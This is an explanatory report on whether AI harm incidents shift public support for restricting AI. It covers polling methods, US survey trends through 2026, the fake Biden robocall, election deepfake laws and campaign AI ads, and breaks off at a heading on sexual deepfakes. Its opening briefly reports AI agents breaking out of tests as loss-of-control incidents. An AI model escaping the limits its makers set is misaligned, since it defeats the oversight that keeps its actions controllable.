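# How AI Harm Incidents Change Public Support for Restricting AI

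## How to tell whether an incident changed public opinion

An AI harm incident is an episode in which an AI system does visible harm or helps someone do it. In a misuse incident, a person uses AI to harm others, for example by cloning a politician's voice to mislead voters or by making fake nude pictures of a classmate. In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system does harm, or breaks the limits its makers set, without being told to. News outlets reported many incidents of both kinds between 2024 and 2026, including election fakes, sexual deepfakes, suicides of people who had confided in chatbots, and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) that broke out of tests. Commentators often predict that such an incident will turn the public against AI as a whole.

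People may react to a vivid AI harm in several ways. They may want AI stopped, want only that particular harm outlawed, or hold the same opinion as before but care about it more. A single opinion poll usually cannot distinguish these reactions. A legislature that mistakes one for another will write the wrong law or misjudge how long public support for it will last.

### Which restriction, and how much people care

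A targeted rule limits a named use, protects a named group or imposes a named duty. For example, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 76% of US adults say employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants. A law against apps that make fake nude images is also a targeted rule, even though people commonly call it a ban.

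A sweeping restriction stops or caps a whole class of AI systems or their development. A pollster could test support for one by asking whether the government should prohibit anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. A slowdown is in between, since it lets development continue, but more slowly or only after safety checks. For this, a pollster could ask whether companies should have to hold back a more powerful model until outside experts have found it safe.

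Many polls use vaguer questions. YouGov (2026), an online polling company, asked 1,099 adult US citizens between March 31 and April 2 how much AI should be regulated, and 48% chose "much more" while another 27% chose "somewhat more". Someone who wants labels on AI-generated images and someone who wants the largest data centers shut down can both choose "much more", so a rise in that figure after an incident doesn't show which law people have in mind.

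YouGov's question measures position, which is the side people take. Salience is how important they think the issue is, and measuring it takes a separate question. The classic one asks people to name, unprompted, the most important problem facing the country. Three quarters of a population can favor stricter AI rules while almost nobody names AI as the most important problem. An incident could then multiply the number who name it without changing anyone's position, and politicians would still notice.

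### Four accounts of what a shock does

Political scientists and psychologists have developed four explanations of how the public reacts to shocks. None is about AI, and they give different reasons to expect a shift in opinion to be large or small, brief or lasting, narrow or broad.

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Birkland (2018) considers this definition too broad. Birkland's own definition, from 1997, is much stricter. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, and it must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, concentrated on a definable place or community. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at virtually the same time. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) use this definition to examine whether COVID-19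 was a focusing event. By that standard the pandemic did not qualify, because it built up over weeks and experts had expected something like it. A fake phone call on the eve of an election fits the definition well, unlike harms that surface slowly through lawsuits or company disclosures.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know in advance which events will focus attention. Most disasters bring a burst of coverage, and many have no other effect. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with school shootings, which draw attention but seldom change the law because rival camps flood the debate with their own versions of the problem. They also cite research suggesting that one-off events rarely lead to new policy and that experience with a problem has to accumulate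 first. The theory is mainly about agendas, so it gives grounds to expect a sharp, short rise in attention but much less reason to expect people to switch sides. How broad a law people then ask for depends on whose explanation of the event prevails, so elite cues (signals from politicians, experts or company leaders about what to think of the event) can have a large influence.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works because common things are easier to recall, but other influences on recall cause systematic errors. A deepfake that everyone has seen should therefore raise people's estimate of how common deepfakes are. It gives them no obvious reason to change their estimate of the chance that an AI system escapes from a laboratory, unless they think of both as "AI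 out of control". The effect should therefore be narrow and fade as people forget the example. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how it can instead grow through social influence. People adopt a belief partly because others appear to hold it and partly to protect their own reputation, and each person who voices it makes it more prominent and so more plausible to others. Such a cascade could spread alarm well beyond the original harm.

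The best-known account of how public attention fades is Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which describes an "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can fix the problem quickly. They lose that confidence as they notice what a real solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the arrangement that causes the harm. Downs's example is the car, which causes smog and traffic jams but which millions of people want. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem, some get bored, and a newer problem draws their attention. Interest then stays low, with occasional revivals, though any agency or program created during the period of alarm usually survives. The timing matters to anyone who wants a law. *In Search of the Issue-Attention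 Cycle* (1985), which tested the cycle, found that government organizations were most active on an issue during the peak of public concern or immediately after it.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. Typically, they harm a minority, often under 15% of the population; they result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority; and they are not exciting enough to hold the public's attention by themselves. Sexual deepfakes and chatbot-linked deaths seem to fit. Job loss may not, if most workers come to feel exposed to it. A ban on nude-image apps would take nothing away from ordinary AI users, while a halt to new models would take away something that many people use every day. If Downs is right, support for sweeping restrictions should fall first once people see what they would lose.

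Thermostatic opinion adds government to the picture. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, starts from the fact that pollsters usually ask whether people want "more" or "less" of something. The answer, $R$, is a gap between the level of policy the public prefers, $P^*$, and the level it believes it has, $P$:

$$R = P^{*} - P, \qquad \Delta R = \Delta P^{*} - \Delta P$$

Demand for more can rise because people want more than before or because policy provides less. It falls when policy provides more. Wlezien tested this using survey data from 1973 to 1991 on American attitudes to federal spending, and found that support for more spending on defense and on a set of social programs fell after Congress appropriated more and rose after it appropriated less. For defense, Wlezien let the preferred level, $P^*$, vary with how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. An AI incident could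 similarly be a threat that raises $P^*$.

Suppose we score the strictness of AI law from 0 to 100. The public prefers 60 and current law scores 40, so the gap is 20. An incident raises the public's preferred level to 65 and the gap to 25. Congress then passes a law that raises the score to 55, and the gap falls to 10. Because the gap is smaller, a pollster who now asks about "more regulation" finds less demand than before the incident, even though the public wants stricter rules than it did then. Conversely, a government that loosens the rules can increase demand for regulation without any incident.

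The thermostat model doesn't apply to every issue. Wlezien expected it to hold where policy is clear and salient. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka report that television and newspapers give a good signal of which way national policy is heading, but federal budgets are easier to follow than AI law. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner also confine the model to partisan issues and offer different models for nonpartisan issues and for long cultural shifts. The partisan gap on AI is small, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey wanting strict regulation, so the thermostat model may be a poor guide to opinion on AI for now.

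### A poll taken after the event

A single poll taken after an incident is the most common evidence that public opinion changed, and also the weakest. If a pollster asks about AI a week after an incident and news outlets report that 70% of the public wants action, the same share may have wanted it the month before. Asking people directly whether the news changed their minds does not help much, because those who were already worried can say yes to express that worry.

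A single poll can at least show how much room there was for a change. Support that is already very high cannot rise much further, which survey researchers call a ceiling effect. In the Rutgers survey, 77% want schools to disclose when AI evaluates students and fewer than 6% disagree, so there are few opponents for an incident to convert. When support is near the ceiling, the strength of the answers can still show a change. In YouGov's poll, the share who want more regulation, 75%, has little room to grow, but the share who chose "much more", 48%, could still grow a lot.

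### The same question twice

A tracking question, one that a pollster asks in the same words at several dates, supplies the missing "before". It is then tempting to treat any difference between two readings as a change of opinion. Each poll interviews only a sample, though, and the difference between two samples carries the error of both. Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula for two independent polls, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two proportions and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of people interviewed:

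$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If support moves from 50% to 54% between two polls of 1,000 people each, the first term under the root is 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000 = 0.00025, and the second is 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000 = 0.000248. The root of their sum is 0.0223, and 1.96 times that is 0.044, a margin of 4.4 points. The true change could plausibly be between a fall of 0.4 points and a rise of 8.4, so the move could be chance. It looks more solid than it is because the margin for each poll alone is only about 3 points. Franklin's example is a drop in George W. Bush's approval rating from 36% to 32% between two polls of about 1,000 people in early 2007. The margin for that change was 4.15 points, slightly larger than the drop.

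Opinion may still have changed, because two polls of 1,000 people often miss shifts of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 50% to 54%, a pollster would need roughly 2,400 people in each poll. Changes within subgroups are even harder to detect. With 200 respondents under 30 in each poll, the margin of error for a change among them is close to 10 points.

Real margins of error are usually wider than the formula gives. Pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, and Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that weighting increases the variability of the result. If it raises the variance by half, the 4.4 points become 5.4. The formula also assumes a probability sample, which ABC News' *Sampling Error* describes as one where everyone in the population has a known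 chance of selection. The Rutgers survey recruited online respondents to fill quotas, so strictly speaking the formula does not apply to it. The best remedy is to look at more polls. Pew Research Center advises that two election polls are almost never enough to establish a change, but that a run of polls drifting the same way can be good evidence even if each step is within the margin.

Differences in question wording can distort a comparison between polls more than differences in sampling. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a survey series with Bentley University, reports that 39% of US adults say AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% chose harm. The questions cover slightly different things, but the larger difference is probably in the answer options. Gallup lets people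 say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose, while Quinnipiac lists only good and harm. If one poll were taken before an incident and the other after it, comparing them would suggest a 16-point rise or fall, depending on their order, even if opinion had not changed. Polls on regulation have the same problem. YouGov found 75% support for more regulation in the spring of 2026. In the summer, Rutgers found 59% support for strict regulation, against 25% for minimal regulation that promotes innovation. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that support fell, because Rutgers asked people to choose between two goals and drew its sample differently.

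Offering a "not sure" option also changes poll results. When YouGov asked about preemption, a federal measure that would stop states from making their own AI laws, 31% were in favor, 40% were against and 30% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, 56% were against. If a pollster offered "not sure" before an incident and dropped it afterwards, the poll would show a jump in opposition even if nobody had changed their mind.

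Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that AI is a shifting concept, so even answers to an identically repeated question may not be fully comparable. The same person may have thought of a voice assistant when asked about "AI" in 2021, and of a program that does a colleague's job when asked in 2026. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, and still listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field.

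### A survey in the field when the news breaks

Tracking polls are often a year apart, and other events in that time can also change opinion. A much tighter comparison is possible when an incident happens during a survey. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) describes the method, which uses people who answered before the event as the control group and people who answered after it as the treatment group. Everyone gets the same questions from the same pollster within a few weeks. If people's interview dates are unrelated to their opinions, the event splits the sample almost at random. The paper's example is the January 2015 attack on the offices of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, which happened while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in France.

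The design rests on two assumptions. The first is that only the event makes later answers differ from earlier ones. This can fail if something else happens at the same time. The 2016 truck attack in Nice came on Bastille Day, for example, so a change in political attitudes might reflect the attack or the national holiday. It can also fail if opinion was already changing. If support was already rising, it will be higher after almost any date, whether or not anything happened that day. Reactions to the event are another problem. If a president denounces a deepfake within hours, the survey can measure only the combined effect of the deepfake and the denunciation on later respondents. Muñoz and colleagues suggest studying several events of the same type, so that the peculiarities of each average out.

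The other assumption is that early and late respondents are the same sort of people, but often they are not. In 18 of the 21 countries that Muñoz and colleagues examined, people who needed more contact attempts were interviewed significantly later. Early respondents tended to be older, less educated and out of work or retired. This is a serious problem for surveys about AI, because views differ by age. In 2024, 59% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 39% of those under 30, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). A survey that reached retired people in its first week and young workers in its third could have shown concern falling even if there had been no news. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a 2026 thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, examines a similar problem that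 arises when interviewers move from region to region. Researchers can check whether early and late respondents match on age, education and place, adjust for differences, and see whether the result holds when they keep only the days closest to the event. They cannot adjust for differences they did not measure, and an event may also change who is willing to answer.

Some people interviewed after an incident will not have heard about it, which shrinks the measured change. If half the later respondents never heard of the incident and the other half moved by 8 points, the survey will show a shift of 4 points. Splitting the sample into before and after groups also makes small effects hard to detect. If the incident happens two thirds of the way through a survey of 1,000 people, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 6.6 points.

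This is still the strongest of the three methods for establishing cause, and only studies that randomly assign people to read about an incident control the comparison better. But a survey that closes ten days after an event can't show whether the change in opinion lasted, which is the question Downs would ask. Answering it requires the tracking series.

### The American trend up to August 2026

Several US survey series cover the period, and any claim about a particular incident has to fit both their percentages and their interview dates.

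| Series | Earlier readings | Latest reading | Date of latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% | 2026 |
| McClain and Park: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% | June 22–28, 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University: government not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% | March 2026 |
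| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% | March 2026 |
| YouGov: AI should be much or somewhat more regulated | none in the same poll | 75% | March 31–April 2, 2026 |
| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% | July 5–August 1, 2026 |

The Pew Research Center series that McClain and Park report is the longest, and it fits poorly with the view that incidents drive opinion. Concern rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became a mass product and before the election fakes, deepfake scandals and chatbot deaths of 2024 to 2026. Over those three years, it stood at 51%, 50% and 52%. The latest wave surveyed about 3,500 people, so a 2-point change is within the margin of error even before weighting widens it.

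A flat total can hide groups moving in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 52% to 47% over the same period. Gallup also finds that opinion is worsening fastest among the young, with 47% of adults under 30 now saying AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Two pollsters found this shift among the young using different questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Rutgers surveys show a similar split by party. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI will act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely moved from 46%. An incident that alarmed one group but not another could likewise fail to show up in the national figure.

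The apparent change in opinion depends on the baseline. In Gallup's series, the belief that AI does more harm than good is up 8 points since 2025 but down one point since 2023. Starting in 2025 could make the past year's events seem to explain the rise, but part of what needs explaining is why the belief became less common between 2023 and 2025.

The clearest movement on regulation is in Quinnipiac's polls, where the share saying that the government is not doing enough rose from 69% to 74%. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for that difference would be roughly 4 points, so the rise exceeds it, though heavy weighting could make the margin larger than the rise. In Wlezien's thermostat model, answers to this kind of question depend on both how much regulation people want and how much they think they are getting, so people may have come to want more or may have decided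 that they were getting less. The share saying the government *is* doing enough fell by only 2 points, and the other 3 points came from "don't know" or no answer. Similarly, of the 11-point rise in the share expecting AI to do more harm in their day-to-day lives, 7 points came from a smaller "don't know" group and 4 from people expecting more good. These are net figures, and individuals may have moved in any direction, but they look more like people forming an opinion than changing one.

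Over the same eleven months, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, a larger change than on the questions about harm or regulation. In Gallup's polling, 79% expect fewer jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In Pew's, 71% expect fewer jobs within twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Worry about work, which can persist without any incident, could account for much of the growth in negative views of AI that people attribute to incidents.

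The poll dates make it fairly clear which changes in opinion came before the summer of 2026. Quinnipiac's trend table lists its two polls under April 16, 2025 and March 30, 2026, which are probably release dates, so the interviews took place a little earlier. The YouGov poll ended on April 2. All of that movement, and the 75% majority for more regulation, therefore came before the summer's incidents. Pew's interviewing ended on June 28, a week into the summer. Gallup's article compares years rather than months, so it isn't enough by itself to establish the order of events. The Rutgers interviews ran through July, but they are compared with results from late 2024, so the 11-point rise in anger covers about twenty months of news of every kind. To show that the summer's incidents changed opinion, the autumn 2026 polls would have to find a rise above the already high spring levels, on questions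 the same pollsters had asked before.

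## The fake Biden robocall and election deepfakes, 2024 to 2026

The first major incident of the period happened on a single evening, so any poll about election fakes falls clearly before or after it. On Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a call or voicemail from what sounded like President Joe Biden. The voice told them to save their vote for November because voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. Biden had not recorded the message, and people who vote in a primary can also vote in November.

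The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, traced the message to Steve Kramer, a veteran political consultant. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote a script that included "malarkey", a favorite word of Biden's, and sent it to an acquaintance who knew AI tools. The acquaintance ran it through ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software, returned two versions the same day and received $150. Kramer had asked a calling firm for about 25,000 calls, and the firm placed 9,581. Voters' phones displayed a number linked to a former chair of the state Democratic Party, whose political committee was urging people to write in Biden's name.

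Kramer admitted making the calls. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that he told jurors they were a warning about the dangers of AI. He may have had another motive, since he had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the nomination, but Phillips's campaign denied any involvement. Kramer also told investigators that he had chosen the former party chair for their media contacts, which is consistent with his explanation that the calls were a warning. If it is true, Kramer deliberately staged what Birkland would call a potential focusing event.

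In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. According to CyberScoop, it charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls, then doubled the total because the conduct was egregious. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, according to WBUR (2024). The FCC accused neither of them of breaking the federal robocall law, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2024). It fined Kramer for the misleading phone number, so it could have fined a human impressionist on the same grounds. State prosecutors charged Kramer over the message itself, with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 counts in June 2025.

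### Opinion before the calls

Three months before the calls, the polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC interviewed 1,017 US adults about AI and the coming election (AP-NORC, 2023). When asked whether AI would "do more to increase or decrease the spread of false or misleading information", 58% said increase and 6% said decrease. Eighty-three percent said it was a bad thing for candidates to use AI to create false or misleading images or videos for their ads, and 3% said it was a good thing.

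Before most people had heard of a fake presidential phone call, AP-NORC also asked about two possible federal bans. For "AI generated content that contains false or misleading images in political ads", 66% favored a ban, 10% opposed it and 23% took neither side. For "all AI generated content in political ads", 54% favored a ban and 15% opposed it. Both bans are targeted rules, since they apply only to political ads, but the second would also outlaw an honest ad with an AI-generated background. The same people answered both questions, so the 12-point difference shows how much support a ban loses when it also covers content that isn't misleading.

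### Opinion after the calls

Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, began interviewing likely voters ten days after the calls. Fairclough and Blank report in *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that more than three quarters of these voters were very or somewhat concerned about deepfakes in the November election. Without an earlier poll for comparison, that figure can't show whether the robocall raised concern.

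The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors stronger AI regulation, asked voters about the robocall directly. More than 80% said ElevenLabs should be liable for it, according to *American Voters Support Liability For Companies That Produce Political Deepfakes*. No pollster could have asked that question before the call. The question also describes an outrage and then asks who should be liable, which tends to produce a high figure whatever people previously thought about AI companies.

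In April, three months after the robocall, Elon University surveyed 1,020 adults about how likely various abuses of AI were during the campaign. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *AI & Politics '24* (2024) reports that 73% expected people to use AI to manipulate social media, 70% expected fake information, and 62% expected someone to use AI to convince people not to vote. Kramer's robocall was an example of the last. If it had stuck in people's memories in the way Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability suggests, discouraging people from voting might have ranked first. That expectation may have risen after the call, but the survey has no earlier figures for comparison. Perhaps most of the public had never heard of the call, which reached fewer than 10,000 phones in one small state.

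Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 153 September 2024 Final Topline* (2024) reports the largest of these polls. Between August 26 and September 2, Pew asked 4,878 adults how concerned they were that those trying to influence the election would use AI to spread "fake or misleading information" about the candidates. 30% were extremely concerned, 27% very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned. The combined share who were extremely or very concerned, 57%, was nearly identical among Republicans and Democrats. Pew's published results give no earlier figures for this question either.

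### The nearest things to a matched pair

None of these polls included the same question about election fakes both before and after January 21, 2024. The closest substitutes are pairs of similar questions, but most of the apparent change in opinion between them comes from differences in the answer options.

In October 2023, 65% of AP-NORC's respondents favored having technology companies label all AI content made on their platforms. In early February 2024, after the robocall, Data for Progress found that 83% wanted AI developers to have to label "AI-generated content that is used to influence an election" (Seven Letter, 2024). But AP-NORC let people say they neither favored nor opposed the idea, and 21% did, while Data for Progress asked people to choose between two statements. Counting only respondents who took a side, 84% (65 of 77) favored labels in the AP-NORC poll and 89% (83 of 93)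 did in the Data for Progress poll, which shrinks the gap from 18 points to 5. The remaining gap could easily come from other differences between the polls, since AP-NORC asked all adults about all AI content and Data for Progress asked only likely voters about election content.

Support for banning deceptive ads follows the same pattern. Among AP-NORC respondents who took a side on banning misleading AI images in political ads, 87% were in favor. In the spring of 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters and found that more than eight in ten Republicans and Democrats would prohibit deepfakes in campaign ads. The researchers first gave respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, so the result reflects considered opinion more than a passing mood. Support this high leaves little room for a large rise.

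AP-NORC asked nearly the same question in two polls. In October 2023, 61% of respondents had little or no confidence that information from AI chatbots was reliable and factual. In September 2024, *Majority of Americans don't trust AI-generated election information, poll finds* (Nerozzi, 2024) reported 64% for chatbots' election information in a new AP-NORC poll. The first poll's margin of error was 4.1 points. If the second poll's was similar, the margin for the difference would be 5.8 points, and the 3-point rise could be sampling error. The question is also about whether chatbots get facts right, which people could doubt for reasons unrelated to a cloned voice.

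Pew has tracked a related question, whether technology companies have a responsibility to prevent the misuse of their platforms to influence elections. The share saying yes was 76% in 2018, 78% and then 75% in 2020, and 77% in 2024. The share who were very or somewhat confident that the companies would do so fell from 33% in 2018 to 27% in the summer of 2020 and 20% in 2024. In Wlezien's terms, the gap between what people wanted and what they thought they were getting widened because they thought they were getting less. The decline in confidence began well before 2024, and the last two readings are four years apart, so the robocall can explain little of it.

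Support for wider limits on AI was also high after the calls. In the Maryland survey, 74% favored a new federal agency to enforce AI rules and oversee development, and 77% favored an international regulator for large-scale AI (TMCnet, 2024). These proposals go much further than a ban on fake campaign ads but were nearly as popular. General support for regulation doesn't seem to have depended on the robocall, though. In AIPI's *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*, three quarters of voters said they would choose a candidate who supports regulating AI over one with a hands-off approach. None of these questions was about stopping AI development. On the available evidence, the robocall didn't measurably increase support for targeted rules, which was already high, and nobody measured its effect on support for sweeping restrictions.

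The robocall may have made the issue more salient, since pollsters can ask about ElevenLabs only once people have something to be angry about, but none of these polls measured salience.

### Regulators and legislatures moved faster than opinion

On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the robocall, the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", also covers voices cloned with AI. Because the ruling interpreted an existing law, it didn't need a vote in Congress or a change in public opinion. The AIPI poll found that the public approved of the ruling by the same margin by which it blamed ElevenLabs. A burst of official activity near the peak of attention is what one would expect from research on the issue-attention cycle.

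State legislatures were already moving. Texas and California passed laws against election deepfakes in 2019, and Minnesota, Michigan and Washington followed in 2023. The pace then picked up, and by the end of 2024 about twenty states had such a law. New Hampshire was among them, with a requirement that political ads disclose deceptive AI. The robocall gave sponsors of these bills a vivid example, but a presidential election was coming and voice-cloning tools were getting cheaper, and either could have had the same effect. Most of the laws either require a label or prohibit deceptive fakes of candidates in the weeks before a vote. Both are targeted rules. (Laws on sexual deepfakes spread through the states separately.)

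California's 2024 laws were soon challenged in court. One of them, AB 2839, prohibited people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued as soon as the governor signed it. In October 2024 John Mendez, a federal district judge in Sacramento, blocked nearly all of the law because it probably violated the First Amendment. He left in force only a requirement to disclose AI in audio-only messages. In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839 and a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. He struck down the companion law because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. But in January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota refused, on procedural grounds, to suspend that state's law.

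### The free-speech objection

Opponents of these laws argue that the government has less business deciding what is true in political speech than in any other kind. They say an official who can punish a "deceptive" video of a candidate can also punish satire or a harsh but fair attack, and that the officials who write the laws are also candidates. In early 2026, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organization, was following bills in 14 states that would criminalize some AI depictions of politicians.

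FIRE also supports its case with a survey of 1,000 Americans from January 20 to 27, 2026, reported in *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026). In the survey, 72% were at least somewhat concerned that politicians could use laws restricting AI-generated content to suppress criticism of elected officials, including 41% who were very or extremely concerned. Ninety-two percent said it was at least somewhat important that governments protect free speech when they regulate AI. Respondents worried less about parody, with 48% saying they had little or no concern about the effect of AI laws on comedians.

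The same person could give these answers and also support a ban on deceptive fakes, as more than 80% did in other polls. Someone may want to outlaw a fabricated video of a candidate and still fear that a governor would stretch the law to cover a cartoon. FIRE asked about the possible abuse of a law, while AP-NORC and the Maryland researchers asked about the fakes themselves. None of them made people choose between preventing fakes and preventing abuse of the law. The 92% figure includes everyone who thinks free speech is at least somewhat important, so it is unsurprising that it is so high. In the same survey, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI.

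Defenders of the laws can reply that a cloned voice giving voters false reasons to stay home is closer to fraud than to opinion, and that a narrow law can cover it without restricting parody. Their better argument is that other remedies can come too late to restore a lost vote. Existing law already lets people sue over lies that damage their reputation, and opponents say that candidates can simply answer a fake with the truth. But Kramer's calls had all gone out by 7:12 on a Sunday evening, the polls opened on Tuesday, and the jury's verdict came almost 17 months later.

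A compromise would be to require labels without restricting the content. Judges generally find a disclosure rule easier to accept than a ban, although Mendez objected even to California's label because the required text would have filled Kohls's whole screen. Voters, however, don't seem to think a label solves the problem. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a survey of 1,568 likely voters for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. In the survey, 95% said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 93% still said so when the video carried a notice.

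### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns still spent far more on AI-generated ads in the 2026 cycle than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had detected less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. In May 2026, it counted 33 AI-generated ads and about $20 million in spending for the new cycle. By September, it had counted 164 ads and just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Its count through October 11 was 220 videos and more than $137 million (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). After the election, the reported total was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*,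 2026).

Most of that money did not pay for anything like the Biden robocall. The Wesleyan researchers count any ad made at least partly with AI, even if AI only generated a handshake to replace stock footage. At the other extreme, an ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue on God and gender. Talarico called the ad a lie about a candidate and said he had tried to pass a law banning such deepfakes.

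More than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose that they used AI. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and looking for AI visuals. Labeled ads are easy to find this way, but an unlabeled ad is counted only if a journalist or researcher notices the AI, so the best-made undisclosed fakes are the most likely to be missing. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the gaps in disclosure on a patchwork of state laws. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, although large majorities have wanted labels since at least 2023.

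### Whether people grew used to fakes

As fakes became much more common, voters might have grown more alarmed or more tolerant. No 2026 result has been published for Pew's 2024 question, so the best available comparison is between AP-NORC's 2023 question on deceptive campaign images and the political consultants' October 2026 question on invented videos. In the AP-NORC poll, 83% called the practice a bad thing and 14% were neutral, so 97% of those who took a side disapproved. In the consultants' poll, 95% called it unacceptable. The wording and samples differ, so the 2-point gap means nothing, but if people had become much more tolerant of fakes, there should be far more than 5% who don't object. Because disapproval started at 97%, a ceiling effect would hide any increase in alarm. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey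 finds* (2025) found 84% in favor of protecting people from unauthorized use of their voice and likeness.

Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favorably to AI ads because their party's leaders support the industry. That may be true of AI ads in general, but it is very unlikely to be true of invented quotations. If Republicans made up 45% of likely voters and accounted for all of the 5% who didn't call the fake video unacceptable, 89% of Republicans would still have objected to it. However, people may condemn the practice in a survey and forgive it when their own candidate does it, and a question about "campaigns" in general can't measure that.

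Rafferty (2026) reported on an October Scripps News poll in *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, and an updated version of the story put the figure at 43%. The poll is a weak measure of deception, since people who are still fooled don't know it, and others may blame AI for an ordinary misleading ad. But it does measure how many people feel that election fakes have affected them personally, and that number is far larger than 9,581 robocalls could have reached.

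But the midterm ads fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event less well than the robocall did. They appeared over many months in many states, and the whole country never learned of them at once. Ridout worries that voters will decide they can't know what to believe and so believe nothing, a reaction different from both alarm and indifference. Polls about support for AI laws would not detect this, because a person who has given up on telling real videos from fake ones may still favor a ban, as most people did in 2023, but expect less from it.

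## Sexual deepfakes, from Taylor Swift to Grok

In late January 2024, a few days after the Biden robocall, people on the message board 4chan and on X spread AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. One post on X reportedly drew more than 47 million views before the company removed it. X blocked searches for Swift's name for several days, and Microsoft changed its image generator, Designer, to prevent further abuse.

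Almost two years later, X users began asking Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to undress ordinary women and children in photographs, and it posted millions of the resulting images. Both episodes were misuse incidents, because a person asked for each picture. Pollsters studied the Grok episode much more closely, and a few of their questions let us compare support for narrow and broad remedies.

### The Swift images and the Take It Down Act

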